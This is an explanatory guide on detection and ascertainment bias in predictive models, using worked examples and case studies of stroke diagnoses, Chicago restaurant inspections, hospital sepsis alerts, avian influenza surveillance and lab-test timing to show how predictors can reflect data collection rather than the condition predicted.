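# How to tell whether a model's predictors reflect data collection instead of the thing being predicted

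## Why a model can predict the record and miss the thing recorded

A predictive model is a statistical rule that takes facts about a person or place, called *predictors* or features, and estimates how likely some event is. Developers fit such rules to past records, such as hospital files, police reports, inspection logs and wildlife surveys. They want to predict the *target*, the real event or condition, such as having a disease. Their data instead contain the *recorded outcome*, an entry that stands for the target, such as a diagnosis code. That entry exists only if someone looked and wrote it down.

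When a model predicts a disease, a variable can reach the top of its ranking because it marks people who were examined more closely, even if the disease is no more common among them. Yet people often read a model's predictors as findings about the world. A variable becomes a *model-recommended predictor* when an algorithm's selection or importance ranking puts it forward, or when an AI agent (a language model that carries out a whole data analysis using tools) does. The *overseer* is the person or body that has to accept or reject it.

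In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) fitted a model to medical records and looked at which variables most strongly predicted a stroke diagnosis. A previous stroke was near the top, as doctors would expect, but so were an accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, a screening for colon cancer, and sinusitis.

It is hard to find a physiological explanation that covers all four predictors. An injury to the neck can damage an artery, and an infected sinus causes inflammation, but the breast finding and the colon screening are much harder to connect to stroke. All four do end up in the files of people who go to the doctor. A person with blocked sinuses who stays at home has no sinusitis on record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that the odd predictors mark people who use health care, and that these people are more likely to get a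 diagnosis when they have a stroke. If they are right, the odd predictors should do much worse in a model that predicts death than in one that predicts stroke diagnoses, because death is a *hard outcome*, one that is recorded almost regardless of how much care a person uses.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) describes three of the odd predictors (colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury) as statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those three. But significance bears only on whether an association would turn up again in another sample from the same records, not on where the association comes from. The sizes and exact order of the predictors deserve less trust, since any list of "top" predictors favours variables whose estimates happened to come out high. The argument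 depends on the kind of variable that came up, so it holds whatever the order.

### The record is a product of two probabilities

It helps to specify exactly what a medical model predicts. Obermeyer and Mullainathan do this for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*. A cardiologist would define the condition by the blockage in the arteries, but the blockage itself isn't in the data set. The data may contain a level of troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) or a certain pattern on an electrocardiogram, and the developer has to choose one of these to predict. Each is recorded only for patients who had the relevant test.

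*Detection effort* is the amount of searching done per person or place, such as the number of tests, visits, patrols, inspections or studies. *Detection probability* is the chance that a true case ends up in the records. More effort usually raises this probability, though not always by much, because a poor test repeated five times may miss the same cases each time.

Now write x for everything the model knows about a person. Suppose that there are no false positives, so that every recorded case is a true one. Then a person has a recorded outcome exactly when two things hold: the person has the condition, and someone detected it. The ordinary rule for the probability of two things together gives

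P(recorded | x) = P(target | x) × P(detected | target, x)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance of a record for people with features x. The first factor on the right is how common the condition really is among them, and the second is the detection probability for those who have it. A model that learns from records estimates the left side, but the overseer usually wants the first factor on the right. The two are proportional only if the detection probability doesn't vary with x.

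In a study of missed stroke diagnoses, Philip found that Black stroke patients were 11.5 percentage points less likely to get tests in line with the stroke protocol. Among patients who did get adequate testing, the rate of misdiagnosis did not differ significantly by race, and differences in testing accounted for over 90% of the gap in missed diagnoses. A model fitted to such diagnoses would underestimate risk for Black patients even if the test were perfect, because they are less likely to be adequately tested.

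Philip also put false positives at about 0.03%. At that rate, the assumption behind the formula is safe for common conditions but not for rare ones. If 5% of a group is ill and doctors detect a fifth of the cases, true entries cover 1% of the group and false ones only about 0.03%. If one person in a thousand is ill and doctors detect the same share, true entries cover 0.02% of the group and false ones 0.03%, so most of the recorded cases would be mistakes. False positives also tend to accumulate among the same closely watched people, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Dropping the assumption therefore usually makes the problem worse.

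*Ascertainment bias* is the systematic error that results when some cases are more likely than others to be found or included. *Detection bias*, or surveillance bias, is the special case in which people with a suspected risk factor are examined more closely. The sinusitis code in the stroke model is a plausible example of detection bias.

### A clinic where visiting looks like a disease

A hypothetical clinic has 10,000 patients, half of whom visit often and half rarely. An illness is equally common in both groups, but doctors detect 80% of the cases among frequent visitors and only 20% among infrequent visitors.

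| | Frequent visitors | Rare visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Truly ill | 250 (5%) | 250 (5%) |
| Share of true cases detected | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 50 |
| Recorded rate | 4% | 1% |

The risk ratio, the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, is 4 in the records, but the true ratio is 1. Anyone who analyses this file without knowing how the data were collected will report that frequent visitors have four times the risk.

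The usual measure of a model's performance, the AUC ("area under the curve"), doesn't show whether the model predicts the thing recorded or only the record. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.50 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Suppose the model here only ranks frequent visitors above rare ones. Frequent visitors make up 80% of the recorded cases and about 49% of everyone else. A random recorded case outranks a random non-case about 41% of the time and ties with it about 50% of the time, so the AUC is roughly 0.65, allowing for rounding. Measured against who is actually ill, the same ranking scores 0.50, because frequent visitors make up half of the ill and half of the healthy.

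An AUC of 0.65 is modest, but it shows that this single variable carries information about which files contain a diagnosis. Many people would take it as information about who has the condition.

Testing the model on patients whom the developer held back from training won't expose this, because those patients went through the same clinic. Researchers judge a model's accuracy by how well its outputs match the labels in a test set, which Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls the "label-matching conception of accuracy." Tal points out that the AUC is also a function of these matches and mismatches. Tal argues that physicians instead want to predict the diagnosis a patient *would* receive if everyone with the same symptoms got a timely and accurate work-up, a prediction that is 5% for every patient in the clinic.

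With the same habits of visiting and testing, more data makes the estimate of the recorded risk ratio converge on 4, not 1. With 10,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 5.4. With a million, it runs from about 3.9 to 4.1.

A clinic whose doctors miss nobody could produce exactly the same file if 4% of frequent visitors and 1% of rare visitors really were ill. It would also record 200 cases in one group and 50 in the other. The ratio of 4 would then be genuine, and frequent visits would be a useful warning sign, perhaps because people come in when they feel unwell. No method that uses only the visits and the diagnoses can tell the two clinics apart, because their data are identical. Separating the factors requires information from outside the file: knowledge of who got tested and why, an outcome that doesn't depend on testing, or a *random check*, in which people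 are chosen for examination by lot instead of on suspicion.

A stronger model can make this problem harder to find and fix. Suppose a developer in the first clinic grows suspicious and deletes the visit count. A simple model may then lose the pattern, but a flexible one with thousands of other variables can rebuild the count from records of screenings, sinus infections and up-to-date vaccinations. These variables look more medical than "number of visits", so a reader is less likely to question them. This is one way a model can end up with a list of predictors like the stroke model's.

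The clinic's doctors missed 250 ill patients, of whom 200 are rare visitors and 50 are frequent visitors. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to examine next would start with the frequent visitors and put off the group with most of the missed cases.

Most real predictors reflect both the event and its detection. A previous stroke raises the risk of another one, and it also makes a doctor quicker to order a scan when the patient comes in dizzy. Both factors in the formula go up, and the model's coefficient combines them. So the overseer often needs to ask how much of a predictor's coefficient comes from detection. The fact that some of it does is no reason to discard the predictor.

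### Three routes from looking to the data

In the clinic, detection affects the recorded outcome. It can also affect the predictors and who is included in the data. According to the abstract of the stroke paper, health data measure both the outcome and the predictors imperfectly.

**Detection shapes the outcome label.** A person who has a disease but no diagnosis enters the training data as healthy, and the model learns from that label as if it were correct. The same error occurs outside medicine. A restaurant inspected every month will have more violations on file than an equally dirty one inspected every third year, because violations that inspectors miss are counted as absent. A model trained on those files will then treat whatever the frequently inspected restaurants have in common as a sign of dirtiness.

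**Predictors themselves reflect how people collected the data.** A colon cancer screening is a check for disease. Sinusitis is a real illness, but its code appears in the record only if the patient also had a visit. *Process variables*, such as the hour of a test, the scanner or the inspector, describe only how people gathered the data. A missing entry is also ambiguous, because "no previous stroke" in a file may mean that the patient never had one or that nobody recorded it.

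A predictor that reflects data collection can still be useful. Doctors order scans for patients who worry them, and their worry is often justified, so a scan order can predict real disease. But the model is then relying on the doctor's suspicion. Obermeyer and Mullainathan similarly warn that models trained on human labels learn human judgment. Such a predictor works as long as the doctors keep their habits, and it is of little use where nobody has yet examined the patient.

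An input that reflects how much medical attention patients received helps predict an outcome whose diagnosis also depends on that attention. This seems to have happened in the stroke model. Wang and colleagues classify the example as "modeling bias", which they define as a fault in a model's design, and reserve "label bias" for a badly chosen outcome. That classification is understandable, since sinusitis is an input that someone chose to include. But it could mislead a developer about the remedy, because removing sinusitis would leave the stroke diagnoses just as uneven.

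**Many data sets contain only people who were tested.** Such data can mislead even when every label is correct. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) faced this problem with heart attacks in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. Patients whom doctors chose not to test have no test results, so nobody can directly check a model's predictions for them. Tal gives a similar example from skin cancer. A biopsy may be highly reliable, but Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the data used to train a screening tool may include few of their early-stage samples.

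Selective testing can also make a predictor look protective when it isn't. Suppose 1,000 people have some risk marker, 1,000 don't, and 10% of each group are ill. Doctors test everyone who has the marker, but test the others only when they suspect illness. In that second group, they test 80 of the 100 ill people and 180 of the 900 healthy ones. Among the people tested, 10% of those with the marker are ill (100 of 1,000), compared with 31% of those without it (80 of 260). The marker has no connection with the illness, and looks protective only because doctors tested everyone who had it and tested the others selectively. Since selective testing can make a predictor's association with illness look lower as well as higher, an overseer who distrusts only positive associations will miss this error.

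Each of these problems needs a different fix. If missed cases are recorded as healthy people, researchers have to find out how many there are. If a predictor exists only because someone was examined, they have to ask what it would mean for a person nobody has examined. If untested people are missing from the data, relabelling the existing records will not add them.

### Problems that resemble detection bias

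Besides its use in judging accuracy, Tal's counterfactual helps distinguish detection problems from related ones. If everyone had received the same examination, equally good and equally prompt, and the association between the predictor and the recorded outcome would then have disappeared, detection produced that association.

Predictors that reflect ordinary confounding still work in this thought experiment. People who carry a cigarette lighter get lung cancer more often because smoking leads to both, and they would still have more cancer if doctors examined every lung in the country with the same care. Lighters don't cause cancer, but carrying one is a sound predictor of it. A predictor that arises only from detection correlates with the recorded diagnosis and not with the disease, so it fails even to predict the disease. People who are used to hearing that a model "only needs correlation"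 tend to miss this.

Treatment can mislead in another way, and the classic case is easy to mistake for a detection problem. In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. As Tal retells it, a neural network predicted death with an AUC of 0.86, while a rule-learning algorithm trained on the same data produced the rule that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatics did die less often, because doctors sent many of them straight to intensive care. There is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. The data would have been different if all patients had been treated equally, but not if they had only been examined equally. Using a hard outcome such as death therefore protects an overseer fairly well against uneven detection, but not at all against uneven treatment.

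A model may also use information from after the *prediction time*, the moment when it must give its answer. For example, it might "predict" a stroke from a drug that doctors prescribe only after a stroke. This timing error would remain even if detection were perfect.

Lastly, developers can choose the wrong outcome to predict. Health systems have used predicted health cost to choose patients for extra care when they meant to choose by health need. Black patients tend to receive less care and so cost less. As a result, they made up 18% of the patients whom one such algorithm enrolled automatically. Without the bias, they would have made up 47%, according to Mullainathan (2021). The cost records may have been fully accurate, so better detection of costs would not have helped.

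Cost in that programme was a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal on which developers train a system in place of the one they intend. Obermeyer expects the same mechanism in many other sectors, because organisations of all kinds use predicted risk to decide who gets an intervention. A stroke diagnosis that stands in for a stroke is also a proxy objective, but it is harder to notice. A careful reader of the model's documentation can object when "cost" replaces "need", because the words differ. But the diagnosis and the disease usually have the same name, so developers will write in the documentation that the model predicts stroke.

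## Trace how the outcome and each predictor came to be recorded

No analysis of the file could distinguish the clinic that missed cases from the clinic that missed none, but asking the doctors might have. People who collect data usually know whom they examine and why, so the easiest check is to ask them and write down their answers before judging any predictor.

A *recording table* has one row for the recorded outcome and one for each model-recommended predictor. For each row, the overseer or an analyst fills in five columns:

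- who looked
- what prompted them
- when they looked, compared with the prediction time
- what the file holds if nobody looked (a blank, a zero, a "no", or no row at all)
- whether anyone kept the negative results and the number of people, places or samples examined

Wang and colleagues include related questions in their checklist, such as whether developers measured the outcome similarly across subgroups and whether inputs are missing more often in one subgroup. The recording table adds a column for what prompted each record, which is often the most informative column. A blood test that a hospital gives everyone on admission looks the same in the file as one that a doctor ordered because they suspected a problem.

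### From the table to a diagram

The next step is a causal diagram, a sketch in which arrows run from causes to effects. Start with the recorded outcome and draw two arrows into it, from the target and from detection effort. (A hard outcome such as death needs only the arrow from the target.) Then add each predictor, using its row in the table. Four patterns signal trouble:

- Predictor → detection effort. People look harder because of the predictor, as when doctors are quick to scan anyone who has already had a stroke.
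- Detection effort → predictor. The predictor exists only because someone looked.
- Predictor ← something else → detection effort. A cautious person gets vaccinated and also sees a doctor about a dizzy spell.
- Recorded outcome → predictor. Staff entered the predictor in response to the outcome, which is a timing error.

If the arrows in the diagram give a route from the predictor to the recorded outcome that doesn't pass through the target, the predictor could predict the record while carrying no information about the target. There will often be a route through the target as well, and the diagram can't show which of the two is stronger.

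A route stops wherever two arrows point into the same box, because two causes of one thing need not be related. The route continues, however, if the data set contains only cases where that box is "yes". In the earlier example of the harmless marker that looked protective, that box was testing, and the data set included only tested cases.

### Chicago's restaurant inspections

In 2015 the Chicago Department of Public Health began using a model to decide which restaurants its inspectors should visit first. The outcome was whether an inspector would cite at least one critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard. The city published the code and the data, and *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent analysis. It gives enough detail to fill in most of a recording table for the outcome and four of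 the 16 predictors.

| Variable | Who looked | What prompted them | When | If nobody looked | Negatives and numbers kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical violation (outcome) | Inspector on this visit | Routine schedule, usually twice a year | Day of the visit | No row | Yes |
| Critical violation last time | Inspector on the previous visit | Routine schedule | Previous visit | Ask the city: zero or blank? | Yes |
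| Cluster of the last inspector | Nobody; the city derived it | Protecting inspectors' identities | After fitting a fuller model | Ask the city | Does not apply |
| Sanitation complaints nearby | Residents | Whatever they noticed and chose to report | Previous 90 days | Zero | No |
| Daily high temperature | Weather service | Fixed routine | Day of the visit | Blank | Does not apply |

The outcome row is mostly reassuring, except for the "who looked" column. The department left out inspections that followed complaints, because complaints can be skewed. Elsewhere, for example, residents were more likely to report food-borne illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. The department also kept the visits that found nothing wrong, which were about 86% of the 17,075 inspections in the training data.

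The city had sorted its inspectors into six colour-named clusters. Purple inspectors found a critical violation in 40.6% of their inspections and brown inspectors in 2.4%. These two clusters also had the largest coefficients in the model, 1.555 and −1.306, compared with 0.427 for a critical violation at the last inspection. In a logistic regression, raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which a predictor multiplies the odds. A critical violation at the last inspection multiplies a restaurant's odds of another by about 1.5, while having had a purple inspector instead of a brown one at that inspection multiplies them by about 17.

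Kannan and colleagues suggest that the clusters may differ because purple inspectors are stricter, because the restaurants they visit are worse, or both. The re-analysis did not separate these explanations. In support of strictness, they cite research from other places, including a study of 167,574 inspections in Tennessee that found large differences among 190 inspectors. They also cite a study from the Seattle area in which inspectors disagreed on overall scores but were consistent on temperature violations. Food temperature violations are among those that purple inspectors cited most often, so the Seattle result is a weak hint that some of their restaurants really were worse.

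In the diagram, two routes connect the last inspector to the new citation. One runs through restaurant hygiene, the target, because inspectors may work in particular neighbourhoods and hygiene may differ between neighbourhoods. The other does not involve hygiene, since a strict inspector may return to the same restaurant and cite it again.

The model's success in testing doesn't show whether the restaurants were dirty or the inspectors were strict. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* reports that 258 of the 1,637 establishments in the test data, or 16%, had a critical violation. Purple inspectors had made the previous visit to 99 of the establishments, and 43 of those had a violation this time. The cluster therefore predicted citations well, but it would have done so either if the restaurants were dirty or if the same strict inspectors had come back. The city could find out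 by looking only at restaurants where a different inspector made the next visit. If the high rate disappeared there, strictness would be the likely explanation. Outsiders can't check this because the city released only the inspectors' clusters, not their identities.

Kannan and colleagues recommended that the city stop using the clusters, mainly because a restaurant has no control over who inspects it. That is a good argument about fairness, but dropping the clusters would not remove inspectors' strictness from the model, because the last inspector also produced the record of past violations, as the table shows. A strict inspector records more violations, and without the clusters the model would probably put more weight on those records.

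### Hospital sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Many US hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. A high score is useful if it comes before the staff suspect sepsis. But clinicians who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and those orders go into the same record the model uses to make its predictions.

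| Variable | Who looked | What prompted them | When | If nobody looked | Negatives and numbers kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, by the Sepsis-3 definition (outcome) | Clinicians who ordered a culture and antibiotics | Suspected infection | Usually after the first order | "No sepsis" | Yes |
| Antibiotic order | Doctor | Suspected infection | Usually before the sepsis label | "No antibiotic" | Yes |
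| Lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) | Doctor | Suspicion, or a standard bundle of orders | Usually before the sepsis label | Blank | Yes |
| Heart rate | Nurse | Routine rounds, more frequent for worrying patients | Throughout the stay | Blank | Yes |

In the diagram, arrows run from a clinician's suspicion to both the orders and the sepsis label, so a path connects the orders to the label without passing through the illness. That path was particularly short in the first version of Epic's model. The developers had set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

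Because hospitals log the time of every order, researchers can measure how much the alert depends on suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 stays at Michigan's academic hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then evaluated the first version of the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

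| Predictions included | AUC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so flagging patients at random would have done about as well as the model did before the first order.

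The orders probably don't explain the whole drop, because less information of every kind is available earlier in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 is more than half of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model, so more than half of the decline may have little to do with orders.

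The method may also have lowered the last figure. The researchers scored each stay by its highest prediction before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours. Patients without sepsis had no onset to set a cut-off, so the researchers appear to have kept their scores for the whole stay, typically 86 hours. A longer stay gives more chances of a high score. An AUC slightly below chance is therefore not good evidence that the model ranked patients backwards, but it shows that the 0.87 was very little evidence that the model could warn early.

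Epic released a second version in 2022. It relies less on antibiotic orders, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, and hospitals train it on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan, where the first version's AUC had dropped sharply, this restriction lowered the new version's AUC only from 0.82 to 0.80. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

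A second test gave a more mixed result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters, so its scores could not influence orders. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. But when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while a measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure depends on how common sepsis is, so the rise would make sense if sepsis was more common among the patients left in that comparison. In that case, the two AUCs describe different groups and the drop is hard to interpret.

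The new version looks much better on the predictor rows of the table, but its outcome still depends on what clinicians do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out untreated sepsis. Their result therefore shows that the model often flags patients before clinicians act on a suspicion. It can't show whether the model finds the patients who most need an alert, those whom clinicians would never have suspected.

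The "when" column for the outcome matters too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time, so an alert can arrive several hours before the labeled onset and still be too late to help.

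### When nobody recorded the effort

Researchers could test the sepsis model before treatment because the hospital had recorded its checks for sepsis. Many data sets have no such record. In *Short-term associations between wild-bird and mammalian high pathogenic avian influenza detection*, Fatoyinbo (2026) studied whether infected wild birds predict infected mammals in the United States, using monthly counts by state of 18,523 detections in wild birds and 815 in mammals from April 2022 to July 2026.

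Bird counts were strongly associated with mammal detections. When the bird count in a state doubled (strictly, the count plus one, to allow for zeros), the expected number of mammal detections in the same month rose by 57.9% (95% confidence interval 43.5% to 73.8%). A doubling in the previous month was associated with a further 15.9% rise (5.2% to 27.8%). These estimates adjust for the season, the previous month's mammal detections and stable differences between states. Fatoyinbo held back the last six months of data for testing. In those months, including the bird counts reduced the average prediction error by 23.8%, though the model still predicted about 167 mammal detections when there were 101.

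The recording table shows that the files contain only positive detections, with no consistent count of animals tested. If nobody looked for infected animals in a state in a given month, the file holds a zero, the same as if people had tested hundreds and found none, so a zero doesn't show that there were no infected animals.

Suppose a state's bird detections go from 10 to 20 in a month and its mammal detections from 2 to 3. Laboratories may have tested 200 birds and 40 mammals in both months, while infection rose from 5% to 10% in birds and from 5% to 7.5% in mammals. Or infection may have stayed at 5% in both groups, while the number tested rose from 200 to 400 birds and from 40 to 60 mammals. The file would contain the same four detection counts in both cases, but a reader could easily tell them apart if it also included the numbers tested.

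The effort could easily rise for both kinds of animal at once. For example, if a cluster of dead geese gets into the news, people might report more carcasses of every species, which the state laboratory would then test. Fatoyinbo acknowledges that the counts reflect both infection and the chance that someone found, submitted, tested and reported an animal. His adjustment for differences between states accounts for effort that is constant over time, but not for effort that changes from month to month.

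Bird detections in neighbouring states added nothing to the predictions. This is roughly what one would expect if shared effort explained the association, since birds cross state borders but state laboratories mostly work within them. Fatoyinbo raises a similar possibility, but he also notes that averaging over all neighbours could hide a real effect from one of them. Infection that spreads locally would give the same result, so this finding can't distinguish local spread from shared effort.

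Good performance on held-back months doesn't show that the model predicts infection either, because those months came from the same surveillance. The study supports only the claim that bird records predict mammal records. An overseer who needs to know about infection should ask for the numbers tested by species, state and month. If nobody kept them, the overseer can't tell from these data whether infection in birds predicts infection in mammals.

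### How the tracing goes wrong

Derived variables are a common source of wrong entries in a recording table. Chicago formed its colour clusters from the inspectors' coefficients in an earlier, fuller model, although the clusters sound like administrative groups. Because the city grouped inspectors by how strongly they predicted citations, the groups should be expected to predict citations too. It is also unclear which inspector the variable refers to. Kannan and colleagues describe it as the inspector who made the *last* visit, while the City of Chicago lists "Inspector assigned" among its predictors. If that means the person making the current visit, the inspector can affect the citation directly, even without having visited before. An overseer should ask for the code that computes such a variable, since its name doesn't show how it was computed. When an AI agent builds the variables, automated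 provenance checks can do part of this work.

Merging sources can introduce errors even if every row of the table is right. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, tested a system for Santa Clara County, California, that moves a restaurant up the inspection queue when customers post reviews that mention hazards such as pests. Only reviews posted since the last inspection should count, because an inspector has already checked whatever the older ones describe. The review and inspection dates were correct, but an early version compared the reviews with the wrong date, which affected three of the eight restaurants that the county had closed for vermin. For one of them, the system seemed to have given 309 days' warning when the correct figure was 209, and for another, its apparent success disappeared once the date was corrected. It is worth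 giving each join its own line under the table, stating which identifier and which date connect the two sources.

Merged data can also include places with different inspection routines. In March 2019, a user pointed out in the City of Chicago's public code repository that the restaurant model's data included schools, hospitals and other types of facility. Repeated rows can be another problem. In the avian influenza data, 35.6% of the bird rows were exact repeats. Without specimen numbers, Fatoyinbo couldn't tell duplicates from separate birds with the same details, so he ran the analysis both ways. The same-month estimate changed little, from 57.9% to 59.7%.

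Staff practice may differ from the manual, or change while the name of the variable stays the same. Kannan and colleagues noticed that critical violations had become more frequent after 2015 in both routine and complaint inspections. They suspected that restaurants had opened and closed, or that better training had made inspectors stricter. The department's staff gave them another explanation, that the inspection programme had changed after feedback from the state health department. The notes to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspections* data record another change of procedure in July 2018. Different practices can also produce values of the same variable. In the Michigan sepsis data, 38% of lactate orders came from standard bundles of orders, and some of those may reflect hospital protocol more than a doctor's suspicion about a particular patient.

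One remedy is to pick a few dozen records at random and trace each one back with the people who made it. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 patient records this way to confirm that their queries and sepsis labels were accurate. Such a review shows whether the data match the chart. To learn why someone ordered a test, the reviewer has to ask that person, who may not remember. Cells that nobody can fill should stay marked as unknown, and the developer can then measure how well process variables alone predict the outcome.

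## Test how well the collection process predicts by itself

A recording table can show that a predictor depends on who collected the data, but not how much of a model's performance comes from the collection process. To measure that, a developer can fit three models to the same records: one on process variables only, one on measured values only, and one on both. If the hour of a blood test predicts death about as well as the result does, much of the accuracy of a model that uses blood tests may come from doctors' decisions about when to order them.

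### Running the three-model comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Use the recording table to sort the predictors into process variables and measured values. The hour of an order, the number of measurements and the scanner go in the first group. A blood pressure reading goes in the second.
2. Put basic facts such as age and sex into all three models, and fit a fourth model on those facts alone as a baseline.
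3. Fit every model with the same algorithm, to the same people and the same outcome.
4. Compare the models on people whom the developer held back from training. If people have several records each, keep all of a person's records on the same side of the split.
5. Apply the models unchanged at a new site. Then refit them there and compare again.

Some variables, such as diagnoses, are hard to sort into the process group or the values group. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) offer a workable rule in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*. They call data "clinician-initiated" if a clinician's decision produced them, as with a diagnosis, a prescription or a test order that isn't routine for that kind of patient. A test result is never clinician-initiated, even when the order is. A troponin test can therefore supply one variable to the process group (the order) and one to the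 values group (the level).

The values-only model can also use information about the collection process by accident. Software often fills in a missing test result with the average of the known ones, and a flexible model can learn to associate that exact number with a test nobody ordered. The simplest remedy is to run the comparison only among people who have the measurement, although the result then applies only to people like them.

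Refitting at the new site matters because a process variable can be informative at both sites in different ways. Suppose one hospital draws routine blood samples at 6 am and another at 4 am. A 4 am test suggests an emergency at the first hospital but not at the second. The first hospital's model would do badly at the second, but a model refitted there might learn that tests at some other hour suggest an emergency.

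| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process-only model no better than the baseline | These process variables say little about the recorded outcome | Whether unrecorded effort matters |
| Process-only model nearly as good as the combined one | A model could reach most of this performance without any measurements | Whether the combined model does so, and whether the process reflects detection or justified suspicion |
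| Values-only model nearly as good as the combined one | The process variables add little to the values | Whether the outcome depends on detection |
| Combined model clearly better than both others | Each group holds information that the other lacks | Whether that information will last |
| Combined model drops at a new site, values-only model holds up | The combined model relied on local habits | Which habits |
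| All three hold up at a new site | The patterns exist at both sites | Whether both sites share the same detection bias |

The meaning of a high score for the process-only model depends on the outcome. In the hypothetical clinic, visits predicted diagnoses only because visits led to diagnoses. Death is a hard outcome, meaning that it doesn't depend on how closely doctors examine a patient to detect it. If the process predicts death well, the most likely reason is that doctors monitor people most closely when they are already very ill.

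### The hour of a blood test

The largest demonstration is *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), which studied 272 common types of laboratory test in all 669,452 eligible patients whom two Boston hospitals saw from July 2005 to July 2006. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years after that period ended. The hospitals learned of deaths mainly by matching patients to a national death file. That matching makes mistakes, but the outcome is still close to an objective measure of survival.

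The researchers first ignored the test results and looked only at whether a test had taken place. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that whether a test was ordered had a statistically significant association with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of them, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, which were associated with a lower risk of death, included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

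The timing of a white blood cell count can outweigh its result in predicting survival. Among all patients who had the test, 94.3% of those with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But only 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am survived, while at 4 pm survival was 93.0% with a low count and 91.4% with a high one. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Early-morning tests are more common among patients staying in hospital, which accounts for some but not all of the pattern. Biology may also contribute, since some blood measurements vary over the day.

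The researchers then compared two kinds of model for predicting survival from each type of test. One used the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The other used the hour and weekday of the test and, for patients with two consecutive tests of the same type, the time between them. They built the two-test version for 210 types of test. For 36 of these, neither timing nor results improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than results for 118 (68%) of the other 174. A model combining timing and results was the best choice for 127 of the 210 types, timing alone for 21 and results alone for 26.

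The 68% comes from patients with repeated tests, which people often leave out when they quote it. When the researchers used one test per patient, the best single variable was the result or its flag for 126 types of test and the hour or weekday for 118. With pairs of tests, results were best for 68 types and timing for 130. In 76 of those 130, the best variable was the interval between the tests. A short interval is a sign that a doctor is watching the patient closely. Of the patients who had a normal white cell count less than a day after a previous count, only 78.9% survived.

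The study also compared each test's result only with the timing of that same test, so it doesn't show that timing predicts better than everything in a medical record combined. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) offer better evidence on that question in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*. They ran the three-model comparison on 23,426 intensive-care patients at another Boston hospital, predicting death in intensive care within the next 12 hours.

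| Predictors | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Values of vital signs and laboratory tests, plus patient characteristics | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| Number of measurements and gaps between them | 0.76 (0.74 to 0.77) |
| Both | 0.86 (0.84 to 0.87) |

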